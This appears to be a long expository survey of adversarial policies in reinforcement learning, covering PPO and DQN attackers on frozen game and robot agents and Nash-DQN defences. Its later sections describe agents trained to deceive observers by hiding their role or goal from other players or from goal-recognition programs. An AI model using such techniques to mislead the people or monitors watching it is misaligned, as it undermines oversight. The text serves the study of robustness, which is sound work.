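The best bonus depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues also tested IMAP on attackers that perturb a victim's observations, again with sparse rewards. Against a walking robot, the bonus for luring the victim toward a bad state lowered the robot's score from 0.95 to −0.04, while the bonus for new states lowered it only to 0.63. Against a running robot called HalfCheetah, the bonus for new states lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.04, and the luring bonus had no effect. The researchers recommend starting with the bonus for new states and then trying the others, which multiplies the computation needed for a thorough test.

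Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that adding bonuses to the main reward also makes credit assignment unstable, meaning that it is hard to tell which actions led to which reward. Their algorithm, a general training method, uses several intrinsic rewards to build a more informative update for the main reward. An attacker faces the same credit assignment problem.

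### How the recipe has changed since 2025

PPO itself has barely changed in this line of work. Jiang and colleagues changed the reward but used the same learning rate, clipping range, number of parallel games and steps per batch as Gleave and colleagues had six years earlier.

In the ARCS method, the language model GPT-4o writes the adversary's reward function as code. It proposes four versions, and PPO briefly trains a separate adversary on each. GPT-4o then compares the win rates and the contribution of each part of the reward, picks the best version, and writes four new ones based on it. After four rounds, PPO trains the final adversary on the best reward function.

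The resulting reward for You Shall Not Pass gives the adversary 15 points for a win and deducts 6 for a loss. At every step, it also rewards improvements in two scores: a standing score for keeping the body high and steady, and a blocking score for being ahead of the runner and in line with it. The standing score starts with 70% of the weight and the blocking score with 30%, and these weights gradually swap as the adversary wins more games. This reward is dense, meaning that it gives frequent feedback, so even an adversary that loses every game learns which movements bring it closer to blocking the runner.

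The new reward raised the win rate from 51% to 80% in You Shall Not Pass and from 68% to 87% in Kick and Defend. Further training that focused on moments when the victim's mistakes are most damaging raised the rates to 85% and 91%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewards that target a specific victim's weaknesses. The published code for You Shall Not Pass only partly supports this. Standing up and staying in front of the runner would help against any runner, so part of the adversary's success may come from ordinary blocking. A reward for height would also have discouraged the strategy that won Gleave and colleagues' adversary 86% of games. Dense rewards make training faster and more reliable, but they build in the designer's idea of a good attack.

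In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a dense reward from two kinds of victim failure, suffering damage and taking too long on a task. Their adversaries are bystanders in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. They see only part of what happens, so a network with memory estimates the reward at each step from what they can see. In one StarCraft II scenario with two adversaries, training converged after 2 million games, compared with 18 million for a traditional reward. The demonstration used QMIX, which trains teams by learning action values, but Peng and colleagues say the reward also works with a multi-agent version of PPO.

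Another way to deal with the sparse reward is to start from a policy that can already play. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), the attacker in a digital card game is an existing policy that continues training against the frozen victim. Against ByteRL, a strong program for the game, its win rate peaked at 97.0% and averaged 90.1% over the last five measurements. These figures differ enough that it is worth checking whether a reported win rate is a peak or an average.

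Like Holeček and Lisý, McDonald and colleagues used PPO adversaries to test new agents. For each of the four training methods they compared, they trained 15 adversaries, three against each of five victims. The victims won few games, whichever method had trained them. Agents trained with EMAgnet beat those trained with both versions of PPO in direct play, but lost most consistently to the adversaries trained against them. McDonald and colleagues' adversaries trained for 25 million steps, as long as their victims, so the adversaries in Gleave and colleagues' experiments needed little training relative to their victims partly because those victims had trained for so long.

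*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same test to agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. PPO attackers eventually won more than half their games against the agents from every training method compared. They won about 99% of games against an agent trained with PPO in single-player mode. None of the methods came close to an equilibrium, although several were designed for two-player competition.

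Some attackers use a different algorithm instead of PPO. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the victim car with PPO but the adversarial cars with TD3, which also handles continuous actions such as steering. TD3 stores past experience and keeps learning from it, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few updates. Discarding data hardly matters in a fast simulator, but an attacker who must train against a deployed system may not get 20 million steps.

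## When can DQN train the adversary instead?

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) can train the adversary if the adversary chooses from a short list of actions and observes everything that affects what happens next. DQN also reuses stored experience, which could help an attacker who can play only a limited number of games against the victim.

PPO adjusts the probability of each action directly, whereas DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate.

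### Learning the value of each action

DQN builds on an older algorithm called Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, Q-learning calculates a Bellman target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the game has ended, the target is just r. Q-learning then moves its estimate part of the way toward the target:

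$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate, η, determines how far the estimate moves.

In the two-step blocking game, the adversary wins if the victim falls at least once. Suppose a fall ends the game and gives the adversary a reward of 1, the reward is otherwise 0, and there is no discounting. At the second step, the target is then 1 if the victim falls and 0 if it stays up. This victim falls 40% of the time when the adversary lies down and 10% when it blocks, so the estimates settle around 0.4 for lying down and 0.1 for blocking.

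At the first step, a fall again produces a target of 1. If the victim stays up, the target is the value of the best action at the second step, which is 0.4. The estimates therefore settle around 0.64 for lying down and 0.46 for blocking. These are the same numbers that planning backwards gave, but Q-learning finds them without knowing any of the probabilities. A single game changes an estimate only slightly. If the estimate for lying down at the first step is 0.5 and η is 0.1, it rises to 0.55 when the victim falls and drops to 0.49 when the victim stays up.

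DQN's training target uses the best second action even if the adversary did something else in that game. An adversary that lay down and then blocked can still learn from the game what lying down twice is worth. This is off-policy learning. PPO is on-policy, meaning it needs experience from the policy it is improving or a very similar one.

*Reinforcement Learning* gives the conditions under which the table converges to the optimal values, Q*, in a finite MDP. The adversary must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the rewards must be bounded. For each entry, the learning rates must sum to infinity so that learning never stalls, and their squares must have a finite sum so that chance results average out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both requirements. The proof uses the fact that one round of exact updates multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ.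 It also assumes fixed transition probabilities, which require the victim to be frozen.

### From a table to a network

DQN, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013 to play Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network that outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the target:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

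The convergence proof no longer applies, because changing the weights alters the estimates for many states at once. DQN uses two techniques to keep training stable.

DQN stores past steps in a replay memory. Each entry records the observation, the adversary's action, the reward and the next observation. It doesn't need to include the victim's action, since the reward and the next observation already reflect it. DQN trains on random samples from this memory because consecutive steps of a game are very similar, and training on them in order would fit the network too closely to the current stretch of play.

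In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022), Ding, Su and colleagues gave their DQN adversaries a memory of 100,000 steps and used 128 of them in each update. With one update per step of play, each stored step would be used 128 times on average before being replaced. Gleave and colleagues' PPO adversaries trained on each batch four times.

The second device is the target network, an older copy of the network with weights θ⁻, which estimates the value of the next state. Without it, an update that raised the estimate for one state would usually raise the estimate for the next state too, and the target would shift with every update. Ding and colleagues refreshed the copy every 1,000 updates.

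The adversary also has to try actions that currently look bad. DQN usually does this with an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Ding and colleagues started with ε = 1, making every action random, and lowered it to about 0.37 after 100,000 steps and 0.05 after 300,000. After training, the attacker can set ε to 0 to always take the highest-valued action, as *Beyond Reasoning* did with its adversaries in Liar's Poker.

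### What DQN needs from the game

An adversary facing a frozen victim does not need to randomise, so in principle it loses nothing by always taking the highest-valued action, provided the values are correct. Randomising matters when the victim can learn to predict the adversary.

DQN's need for a short list of actions is harder to work around. If a robot had 17 joints and only three possible torques for each, DQN's network would need about 129 million outputs, one for each combination. PPO needs only the centre and width of a bell curve for each joint, which is why PPO, unlike DQN, suits the simulated humanoids.

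The adversary must also observe the state, but games with hidden information can still meet this requirement. In Liar's Poker, each player holds a few secret digits, and the players bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands. The adversary cannot see the victim's digits, but because the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary's own hand and the bids so far determine the odds of everything that follows. An adversary that receives its hand and all of these bids as input therefore faces an ordinary MDP. If it receives only the latest bid, the problem is no longer an MDP, and the adversary may need a network with memory.

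| | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Discrete or continuous | Discrete, from a short list |
| Use of data | A few updates per batch, then discards it | Stores steps and samples them many times |
| Randomised policies | Learns a probability for each action | Picks the highest value; random only while exploring |
| If the victim changes | The next batch comes from the new victim | Old steps stay in memory and describe a victim that no longer exists |

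These differences follow from the design of the algorithms, and they don't show which algorithm finds the stronger attack on a given victim or needs fewer games to find it. Ding and colleagues and *Beyond Reasoning* used only DQN adversaries. The Street Fighter experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* used only PPO adversaries because PPO had already performed well in that game, although its actions are also discrete.

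Neither algorithm learns well if the adversary never wins. In a 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, a chess attacker learned to beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of games. It failed against agents trained on 100,000 or more, probably because it never found a first win to learn from. A DQN adversary that never won would fill its memory with losses, and every action would end up with the same value. If it did win by luck, it could reuse that win many times, but only while the win stayed in memory. In games of 300 steps, a memory of 100,000 steps holds only the last 333 games.

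### How close DQN comes to a best response

Ding and colleagues tested their DQN adversary in two randomly generated games small enough to solve exactly. The smaller game had three states, three actions per player and three steps, and the larger one had six of each. The victim played an exact equilibrium strategy. A best response to it earns 0.296 per episode in the smaller game and 0.131 in the larger one. After 30,000 training episodes, DQN earned 0.269 in the smaller game and 0.049 in the larger one.

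The first shortfall is small enough to be chance, because the averages come from 1,000 games with widely varying results. The second is nearly twice its standard error. The test was also fairly easy. Against an exact equilibrium, all the actions in the adversary's own equilibrium policy are equally good, so the adversary only had to avoid the others. Finding a specific weakness in an imperfect victim may be harder.

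In Liar's Poker, the victim was Solly, a program trained by self-play that played about as well as elite humans in small versions of the game. *Beyond Reasoning* trained DQN adversaries against frozen copies of Solly for a million steps, with a separate adversary for each position at the table. In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against these adversaries and lost 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Against elite humans, it won 48% of 100 hands and lost 4 units per 100, with a standard error of 10. Unlike the DQN result, the human result is compatible with an even match.

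The adversaries used a small network with three layers of 64 units. A version with layers four times as wide and larger training batches did no better, so network size probably did not limit the attack.

In a three-player version, one DQN adversary played against two copies of Solly. The adversary won about 1 unit per round when Solly had trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against the versions trained longest. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Self-play made Solly much harder to exploit but did not remove its weaknesses.

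### DQN adversaries in six video games

Ding and colleagues' main experiment used five two-player Atari games (Boxing, Double Dunk, Pong, Tennis and Surround) and Slime Volleyball. They ended each game after 300 steps to save time. In the Atari games, the agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image, which made the state easier to read.

The victims trained for 50,000 games. Four groups used existing methods:

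- In self-play, each side in turn trained against the other's latest policy.
- In fictitious self-play, each side trained against an even mix of the other's past policies.
- Neural fictitious self-play replaced that mix with a network that imitates the opponent's average past behaviour.
- Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) also kept past policies, but mixed them in the proportions that would be an equilibrium if no other policies existed.

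Two more groups used new methods, Nash-DQN and Nash-DQN-Exploiter, which Ding and colleagues designed to produce agents that are hard to exploit.

The researchers then froze each victim and trained new DQN adversaries against it from scratch for 10,000 games. They smoothed each adversary's reward over neighbouring games and recorded the peak of the smoothed reward. The games are symmetric, so a positive peak means the adversary outscored its victim.

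| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN-Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 68.89 | 89.30 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
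| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

In all five Atari games, the adversaries beat victims trained with each of the four existing methods, after playing a fifth as many training games as the victims had. The exception was Slime Volleyball, where victims trained by self-play and PSRO drew with the adversaries on average.

In Boxing, for example, some victims trained by self-play had learned to stay in a corner and avoid all contact. This worked against ordinary opponents, which had rarely met such behaviour and could not find the victim. Once a DQN adversary discovered how to reach the corner, it soon learned to score heavily there.

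### How Nash-DQN agents learned to resist

An ordinary DQN agent learns one value for each of its own actions, which makes sense only if the opponent's behaviour is fixed. Nash-DQN learns a value Q(s, a, b) for every pair of actions, where a is one player's action and b is the other's. For a given state, these values form a table like the payoff table for rock-paper-scissors. Nash-DQN solves the table for its equilibrium, a pair of randomised policies μ and ν, and uses the equilibrium value of the next state in its target:

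$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a',b'} \mu(a' \mid s')\,\nu(b' \mid s')\,Q_{\theta^-}(s',a',b')$$

At the last step of the two-step blocking game, DQN values lying down at 0.4 because this particular victim takes each stride half the time. Nash-DQN would instead store the chance of a fall for every pair of posture and stride. It would then use the equilibrium value of that table, 0.16, to calculate a value of about 0.29 for the first step, which is the adversary's chance of winning against a victim that plays the equilibrium strategy.

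Nash-DQN-Exploiter adds a second network that learns the best response to the main agent's current policy. This exploiter acts as the opponent during training, so the main agent keeps facing situations it handles badly.

Tabular versions of both methods with more systematic exploration provably find an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game. The neural-network versions explore with an ε-greedy rule and have no such guarantee, so the evidence that they work comes from the results of the attacks.

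Nash-DQN was the hardest victim to exploit in all five Atari games. The DQN adversaries lost to it on average in four of them, by about 75 points in Boxing, but in Surround they beat every type of victim. Ding and colleagues also count Slime Volleyball as a game in which Nash-DQN was not exploitable, but the adversaries' average reward there was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the result is inconclusive.

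Nash-DQN-Exploiter, which trains with an exploiter, did worse than plain Nash-DQN in all five Atari games. In Boxing, its agents lost to the adversaries by about 37 points. It did better in the smaller of the two random games, where the DQN adversary earned 0.31 against it and 0.39 against Nash-DQN.

In a symmetric game, a best response never loses on average, because an equilibrium policy would at least break even. An adversary that loses by 75 points therefore falls well short of a best response. A stronger attacker, or the same one with more training, might still exploit the victim.

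Ding and colleagues tested this by extending the attack from 10,000 to 50,000 matches in every game except Surround. The Nash-DQN and Nash-DQN-Exploiter agents remained hard to exploit in four of the five games, but not in Double Dunk, a basketball game in which each player controls a team of two. The researchers suggest that the victims needed longer training to learn teamwork. After 10,000 matches, the adversaries were still losing slightly to Nash-DQN in Double Dunk, so a developer who stopped the attack then would have missed the weakness.

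Nash-DQN also takes a lot of computation, because it has to solve for an equilibrium at every decision and in every update. The solver took about 1.5 milliseconds for a table with six actions per player. The table grows with the square of the number of actions per player, so 18 actions each give 324 pairs.

### A robber and a police officer that learn together

Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, used DQN to train both sides of a game at once. The adversary is a robber who moves across a grid toward one of several exits. A police officer sees where the robber is but does not know which exit it has chosen. At every step, the officer sends one unit of reinforcements to an exit. The robber wants as few units as possible at its chosen exit when it arrives.

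The robber could walk toward a decoy first to draw reinforcements there. But each extra step gives the officer another unit to deploy, so a long detour can hurt the robber more than it helps.

Each side has its own network, replay memory and reward. Only the robber's input includes the real exit. Mareddy and Maity used reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide learning before the final result is known. The robber receives a large bonus for reaching its exit. At each step, it receives a penalty for units recently stationed there and another that grows with time. Bumping into an obstacle or the edge of the grid adds a further penalty. The robber gets no reward for visiting a decoy, so a detour can help it only by reducing the other penalties.

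The officer's reward depends on which exits the robber has just moved closer to. If there is only one, the officer gains β for sending its unit there and loses β for sending it elsewhere. If there are several, the reward favours the exit with the lowest total of remaining distance and units already present. The officer also earns a bonus for not reinforcing an exit that the robber has already visited and left.

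Mareddy and Maity tested the pair in six environments, starting with a seven-by-seven grid with one real exit and one decoy. The others added more decoys, obstacles, or exits that changed position in each game. The main measure was the percentage of units that the officer sent to decoys. They compared the trained robber with simple robbers that either took the shortest path to the real exit or visited one decoy first.

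| Environment | Shortest path, trained officer | One decoy visit, trained officer | DQN robber, trained officer | DQN robber, random officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 28.6% | 34.0% | 28.6% | 38.9% |
| Two exits, obstacles | 32.0% | 36.0% | 28.6% | 63.6% |
| More exits | 57.1% | 66.0% | 44.4% | 64.3% |
| More exits, obstacles | 57.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| Changing exits | 53.1% | 64.0% | 40.3% | 60.1% |
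| Changing exits, obstacles | 52.8% | 60.2% | 72.3% | 70.3% |

Mareddy and Maity conclude that the robber learned to place its decoy visits precisely, but their results give this only limited support. Against the trained officer, the DQN robber caused more waste than the shortest-path robber in only two of the six environments. Both had obstacles, and simple robbers often collided with them, which cut their games short and makes those comparisons hard to interpret.

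A quick robber faces fewer units in total, so wasting a large share of them is not quite the robber's goal. In the environments without obstacles, this makes the comparison worse for the DQN robber, because no robber can arrive sooner than one on the shortest path. With more than two exits in fixed positions, the officer sent 43% of its units to the real exit when the robber took the shortest path, and 56% when the DQN robber played. The DQN robber should therefore have met more reinforcements on average than if it had taken the shortest path.

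The officer's learning is easier to see. In environments with either more than two exits or obstacles, but not both, it wasted far fewer units on the DQN robber than an officer that acted at random. With both, it did about as badly as the random officer. In the simplest environment, Mareddy and Maity could also compare it with an officer that followed a known equilibrium strategy. They report that the trained officer did as well or better, but in their results the equilibrium officer wasted fewer units against every type of robber. Against the DQN robber, for example, it wasted 26%, compared with 28.6% for the trained officer.

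Much of what the officer learned came from reward shaping. Without it, the officer wasted 46.6% of its units in the two-exit game, where guessing would waste about half.

Unlike in an attack on a frozen victim, the robber's MDP changes whenever the officer changes its policy. The robber's replay memory of 10,000 steps then mixes the current officer's reactions with those of earlier versions, so the Bellman target averages over outdated policies. The officer has the same problem with the robber. The convergence conditions for Q-learning therefore fail even in a small grid, and rewards that level off do not prove that either side has found a best response.

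Mareddy and Maity describe the resulting behaviour as equilibrium-like. In an equilibrium, the robber could not gain by changing only its own policy, but in two of the environments without obstacles it apparently could have gained by taking the shortest path. Ding and colleagues' procedure would test this more strictly by freezing the trained officer, training a new robber against it from scratch, and measuring how much better the new robber does than the original.

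## Is the victim deceived or simply outplayed?

A high win rate shows that an adversarial policy works, but not how. The adversary may just play well. It may also win because seeing it makes the victim act badly, or because the victim draws a false conclusion from what it sees. The remedy depends on the cause. A victim that loses to better play needs more skill, while one that reacts badly to a harmless opponent might do better if it couldn't see that opponent.

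### Three meanings of "mislead"

In the broadest sense, an adversary misleads a victim if seeing the adversary's behaviour leads the victim to take bad actions. The victim may observe accurately and believe nothing false. A goalkeeper who dances on the line can put off a penalty taker who knows exactly what the goalkeeper is doing.

In a narrower sense, deception requires the victim to infer something false about what it cannot observe, such as the adversary's goal or which side the adversary is on. A penalty taker who looks left and then shoots right is trying to make the goalkeeper misjudge where the shot will go.

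The narrowest sense of deception also requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Deception doesn't require words. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief.

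People seem to care more about false beliefs than about bad outcomes when they judge whether something is deceptive. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) measured deception by the listener's regret, which is how much lower its reward is, or how much less accurate its beliefs are, than if it had never heard from the speaker. Fifty people rated how deceptive conversations were in three scenarios, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. Their ratings correlated at 0.25 to 0.67 with the damage to the listener's beliefs, but only at 0.17 to 0.34 with the lost reward. A combination of the two matched the ratings best.

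False beliefs often lead a victim to choose bad actions. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes how a victim with false beliefs miscalculates its Q-values and so picks an action that seems to benefit it but actually benefits the deceiver. However, a victim can also choose a bad action without any false belief.

### Blinding the victim

Gleave and colleagues directly tested whether the runner in You Shall Not Pass falls because of what it sees. They masked the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The blocker could still get in the runner's way.

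| Blocker | Games won by the normal runner | Games won by the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 53% | 22% |
| Adversary | 14% | 99% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent hurt it against the self-play blocker, because it could no longer see the blocker to dodge it, but made it almost unbeatable against the adversary. Masking would not have helped if the adversary had won by physically obstructing the runner. The adversary also made the unmasked runner fall without ever touching it. Together, these results are strong evidence that the adversary wins by misleading the runner through its observations.

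More information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. A trained network isn't guaranteed to do this, and the inputs that help this runner get past an ordinary blocker also give an adversary a way to disrupt the runner.

The results also rule out a simple ranking of the players by strength. The self-play blocker usually beats the masked runner, the masked runner nearly always beats the adversary, and the adversary usually beats the normal runner, which is about as strong as the self-play blocker. The adversary is therefore not a better blocker overall. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Go, where adversaries with a success rate of over 77% against top programs do poorly against ordinary human enthusiasts.

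Gleave and colleagues found the same trend in their other games, but less clearly. The test also doesn't show that the runner made a false inference. The runner received accurate positions and didn't have to guess the blocker's goal, which is always to stop the runner.

### Is strange behaviour enough?

Random and motionless opponents hardly ever won in sumo or You Shall Not Pass, so the victims in those games could cope with unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had optimized against them. This suggests that the adversaries there did not win simply by behaving unlike anything the victims had met in training. In Kick and Defend, however, the kickers often fail on their own, which explains part of an adversary's success without any deception.

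Gleave and colleagues also examined the activations of the victims' networks, which are the numbers a network's internal units produce as it chooses an action. They recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps against each opponent, then fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent. The model gives a likelihood for any new set of activations, and a low likelihood means the network is in an unusual state.

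The adversary produced the least likely activations in the victim, but a random opponent came close. Other ordinary opponents produced activations almost as likely as those in fresh games against the original opponent. In humanoid sumo, however, ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as random opponents did.

The adversary therefore puts the victim's network in an unusual state, but this doesn't explain why the victim loses. A random opponent has nearly the same effect on the network, yet it hardly ever wins in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. Cause and effect are also hard to separate because the network's inputs include the victim's own joints, so a runner that is already falling will probably produce unusual activations whatever made it fall.

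In a two-dimensional map of a Kick and Defend kicker's activations, the points were most spread out against the adversary, less so against a random opponent, and least against an ordinary one. The adversary may be putting the network into many different unusual states, but the map cannot show which of them cause mistakes.

### Does seeing more make a victim easier to attack?

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. Gleave and colleagues expected the same of their victims, since an adversary that controls more of the observation has more combinations to choose from. They compared two versions of sumo, one with humanoids and one with four-legged robots called Ants. The victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions, but only 15 for an Ant's. The adversaries won much less often in the Ant version.

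This fits the hypothesis, but the victim and the adversary also have different bodies in the two versions, and the victims were trained separately. A humanoid balances on two legs and can topple after one bad step, while an Ant stands on four. A cleaner test would keep the same humanoid victim and mask different numbers of the adversary's joints.

An attack can also succeed through very few dimensions of the victim's observation. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) simulated a robot that had to carry two boxes to a cart. The adversary was a simulated human on the other side of a road that neither could cross, so it could affect the robot only by being seen. The robot received 12 numbers that described the whole situation exactly. Only three concerned the human (its two coordinates and the number of boxes it was holding).

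The robot earned 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for placing it on the cart, and lost 0.005 points per time step. An episode lasted at most 500 steps. Lim and Soh used PPO to train five robots alongside a human that moved at random. They then froze each robot and trained three adversaries against it, also with PPO, rewarding each adversary for lowering the robot's score.

With the random human, every robot scored close to the maximum of 6. Adversaries reduced a robot's average score by up to 126%. The drop can exceed 100% because the time penalty can make scores negative. A robot that picks up one box and then stands still until time runs out scores about 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Typically, the human loitered in a small area near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving. In one episode, the robot stopped on the way to its second box and stayed there until the end.

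Some adversaries also worked against robots they hadn't trained against. One trained against the fourth robot lowered the third robot's average score by 6.05 points, and hurt the second robot's performance more than the adversaries trained against it did. This suggests that the robots shared a weakness.

That weakness probably came from the robots' training. The human's position was irrelevant to the task, so an ideal robot would have ignored it. But the network's weights on this input never shrank to zero, so the human could still influence the robot's actions. The random human changed direction so often that it covered little of its side of the map, and the robots had rarely seen it elsewhere.

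Lim and Soh then trained new robots with a human that covered more ground by walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning. These robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points against every adversary. The robots' weights for the human's position were still not zero. Lim and Soh suggest that broader experience had taught the robots to respond correctly wherever the human stood, but they did not test this. It is also unclear from the paper whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots, which would have been a harder test.

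Because the human could not touch or block the robot, this experiment is even cleaner evidence for misleading observations than the masking test. But here too, the robot received correct information, including the human's exact position, and still chose the wrong action.

Gaps in training experience explain the runner's losses in You Shall Not Pass less completely. It had trained against competent blockers, yet it easily beat unfamiliar ones that moved randomly or stayed still. An adversary apparently needs to find the particular unfamiliar situations that the victim handles badly.

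### Rewarding an agent for hiding its role

In the experiments described so far, the adversary earned its reward when the victim failed, regardless of what the victim believed. Other researchers reward an agent for what an observer infers about it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls this approach deceptive reinforcement learning. The observer can be another agent, a person or a monitoring program.

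In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game called Rescue the General, in which players don't know who is on their side. In the main version, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player collects wood. Only the red player can see nearby players' roles.

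The researchers gave red a bonus for actions that would make other players less likely to guess its role. The bonus assumes that an observer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability that a player is red by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a \mid h)}{\sum_z P(z)\, \pi_z(a \mid h)}.$$

Here π_z(a | h) is the probability that a player with role z takes action a, given h, what the observer thinks the player knows. P(z) is the observer's prior probability of role z. Red's bonus is −log ρ, which is positive if the action lowers suspicion and negative if the action raises it.

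Suppose a blue player thinks a stranger is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The stranger, who is red, walks toward some trees. A green player would do this half the time, and a red or blue player a tenth of the time. Then ρ is 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.56, the probability of red falls to 0.11, and the bonus is about 0.59. Now suppose the stranger shoots at the general instead. A red player might do this half the time, and the others 1% of the time. Then ρ is 4.6, the probability of red rises to 0.93, and the red player loses about 1.5.

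The formula depends on what the observer knows. If blue doesn't know that the general is nearby, a shot in that direction looks less suspicious, and red loses less by taking it. Red therefore has to estimate what blue thinks red knows. A separate network learns to make this estimate, using the other players' actual predictions as training targets. Black-box access is not enough for this training because it reveals only the other players' actions.

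Aitchison and colleagues used PPO to train four groups of agents with the bonus and four without it. By the end, blue players gave an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when red had the bonus, and 0.707 when it did not. A blue player who relied only on the number of players in each role would have scored 0.659. The researchers conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.617 figure runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, so blue may have done no worse than a player relying only on the role counts.

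Red's average score improved from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 to 10, so it still lost most of its games. One possible reason is that separate networks predicted roles and chose blue's actions. The researchers used the predictions only to calculate the bonus, and could discard the network that made them after training. A wrong prediction therefore didn't directly make blue act badly, and the experiment doesn't show how much blue's behaviour depended on a false inference.

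Without the bonus, red didn't learn to hide its role. Green did become more deceptive, although nobody rewarded it for this. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to imitate green, so green had to stop looking green to avoid attacks from blue.

Blue and red learned at the same time, so this was not an attack on a victim whose policy was fixed. But the deceived players were reinforcement learning agents with their own goals in the game, while in much other research on deceptive policies, the deceived party is a program whose only task is to infer something.

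### Hiding a goal from an inference program

Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, trained an agent to reach a destination on a map while hiding which of several candidate destinations was the real one. The observer was a goal-recognition program, which assumes that agents take efficient routes. For each candidate goal i, the program adds up how much worse the agent's actions were than the best actions for reaching that goal:

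$$\Delta_i = \sum_t \left[ Q_i(s_t,a_t) - \max_{a'} Q_i(s_t,a') \right]$$

If all the goals start out equally likely, the probability of goal i is proportional to e^{Δ_i}. Suppose there are two goals, and the agent takes the best possible step toward the first, which loses 2 units of value if its actual goal is the second. The program gives the first goal a probability of 1 / (1 + e^{−2}), or 88%. If the agent instead takes a step that loses 0.5 units under either goal, the probabilities stay at 50% each.

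The agent chooses, among the actions that bring it close enough to its real goal, the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. This uncertainty is measured as the entropy of the observer's probabilities for the possible goals. With two goals, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and about 0.53 bits when the split is 88% to 12%.

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes three aims a deceptive policy can have. Diversionary deception makes the observer wrong in any way, targeted deception makes it infer a particular false goal, and equivocal deception makes a real and a false goal seem equally likely. Lewis and Miller's agent is closest to the equivocal type. A philosopher might call this concealment instead of deception, because an uncertain observer doesn't necessarily believe anything false.

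To test whether this uncertainty was useful, Lewis and Miller added a pirate that tried to reach the agent's destination first. The pirate ran the goal-recognition program and headed for the most likely goal. On grid maps, it caught the deceptive agent in 54.0% of trials and an agent that went straight to its goal in 64.5%.

The benefit was smaller than Lewis and Miller had expected, because deception sometimes backfired. In some trials, the agent made its real goal seem less likely to the pirate, but not enough to make another goal the most likely, so the pirate didn't change course and the agent lost time. In others, the pirate switched to a false goal, but that goal lay on the way to the real one, so the switch didn't help the agent. Neither problem would arise for an adversary that earned its reward only from the victim's failure, since it would have no reason to change the victim's beliefs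 unless that helped make the victim fail.

Lewis and Miller's observer was also naive, as it did not account for the possibility that the agent was deceptive. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, replaced it with a neural network that predicted the destination from the first 40% to 60% of each journey and was then trained on the correct answer. Over 400 journeys, Lewis and Miller's method and an earlier one that it built on became steadily less effective, because an observer that learns can use a fixed way of hiding a goal as a clue once it has seen enough examples. By the last journey, the observer could identify the real goal early in the route.

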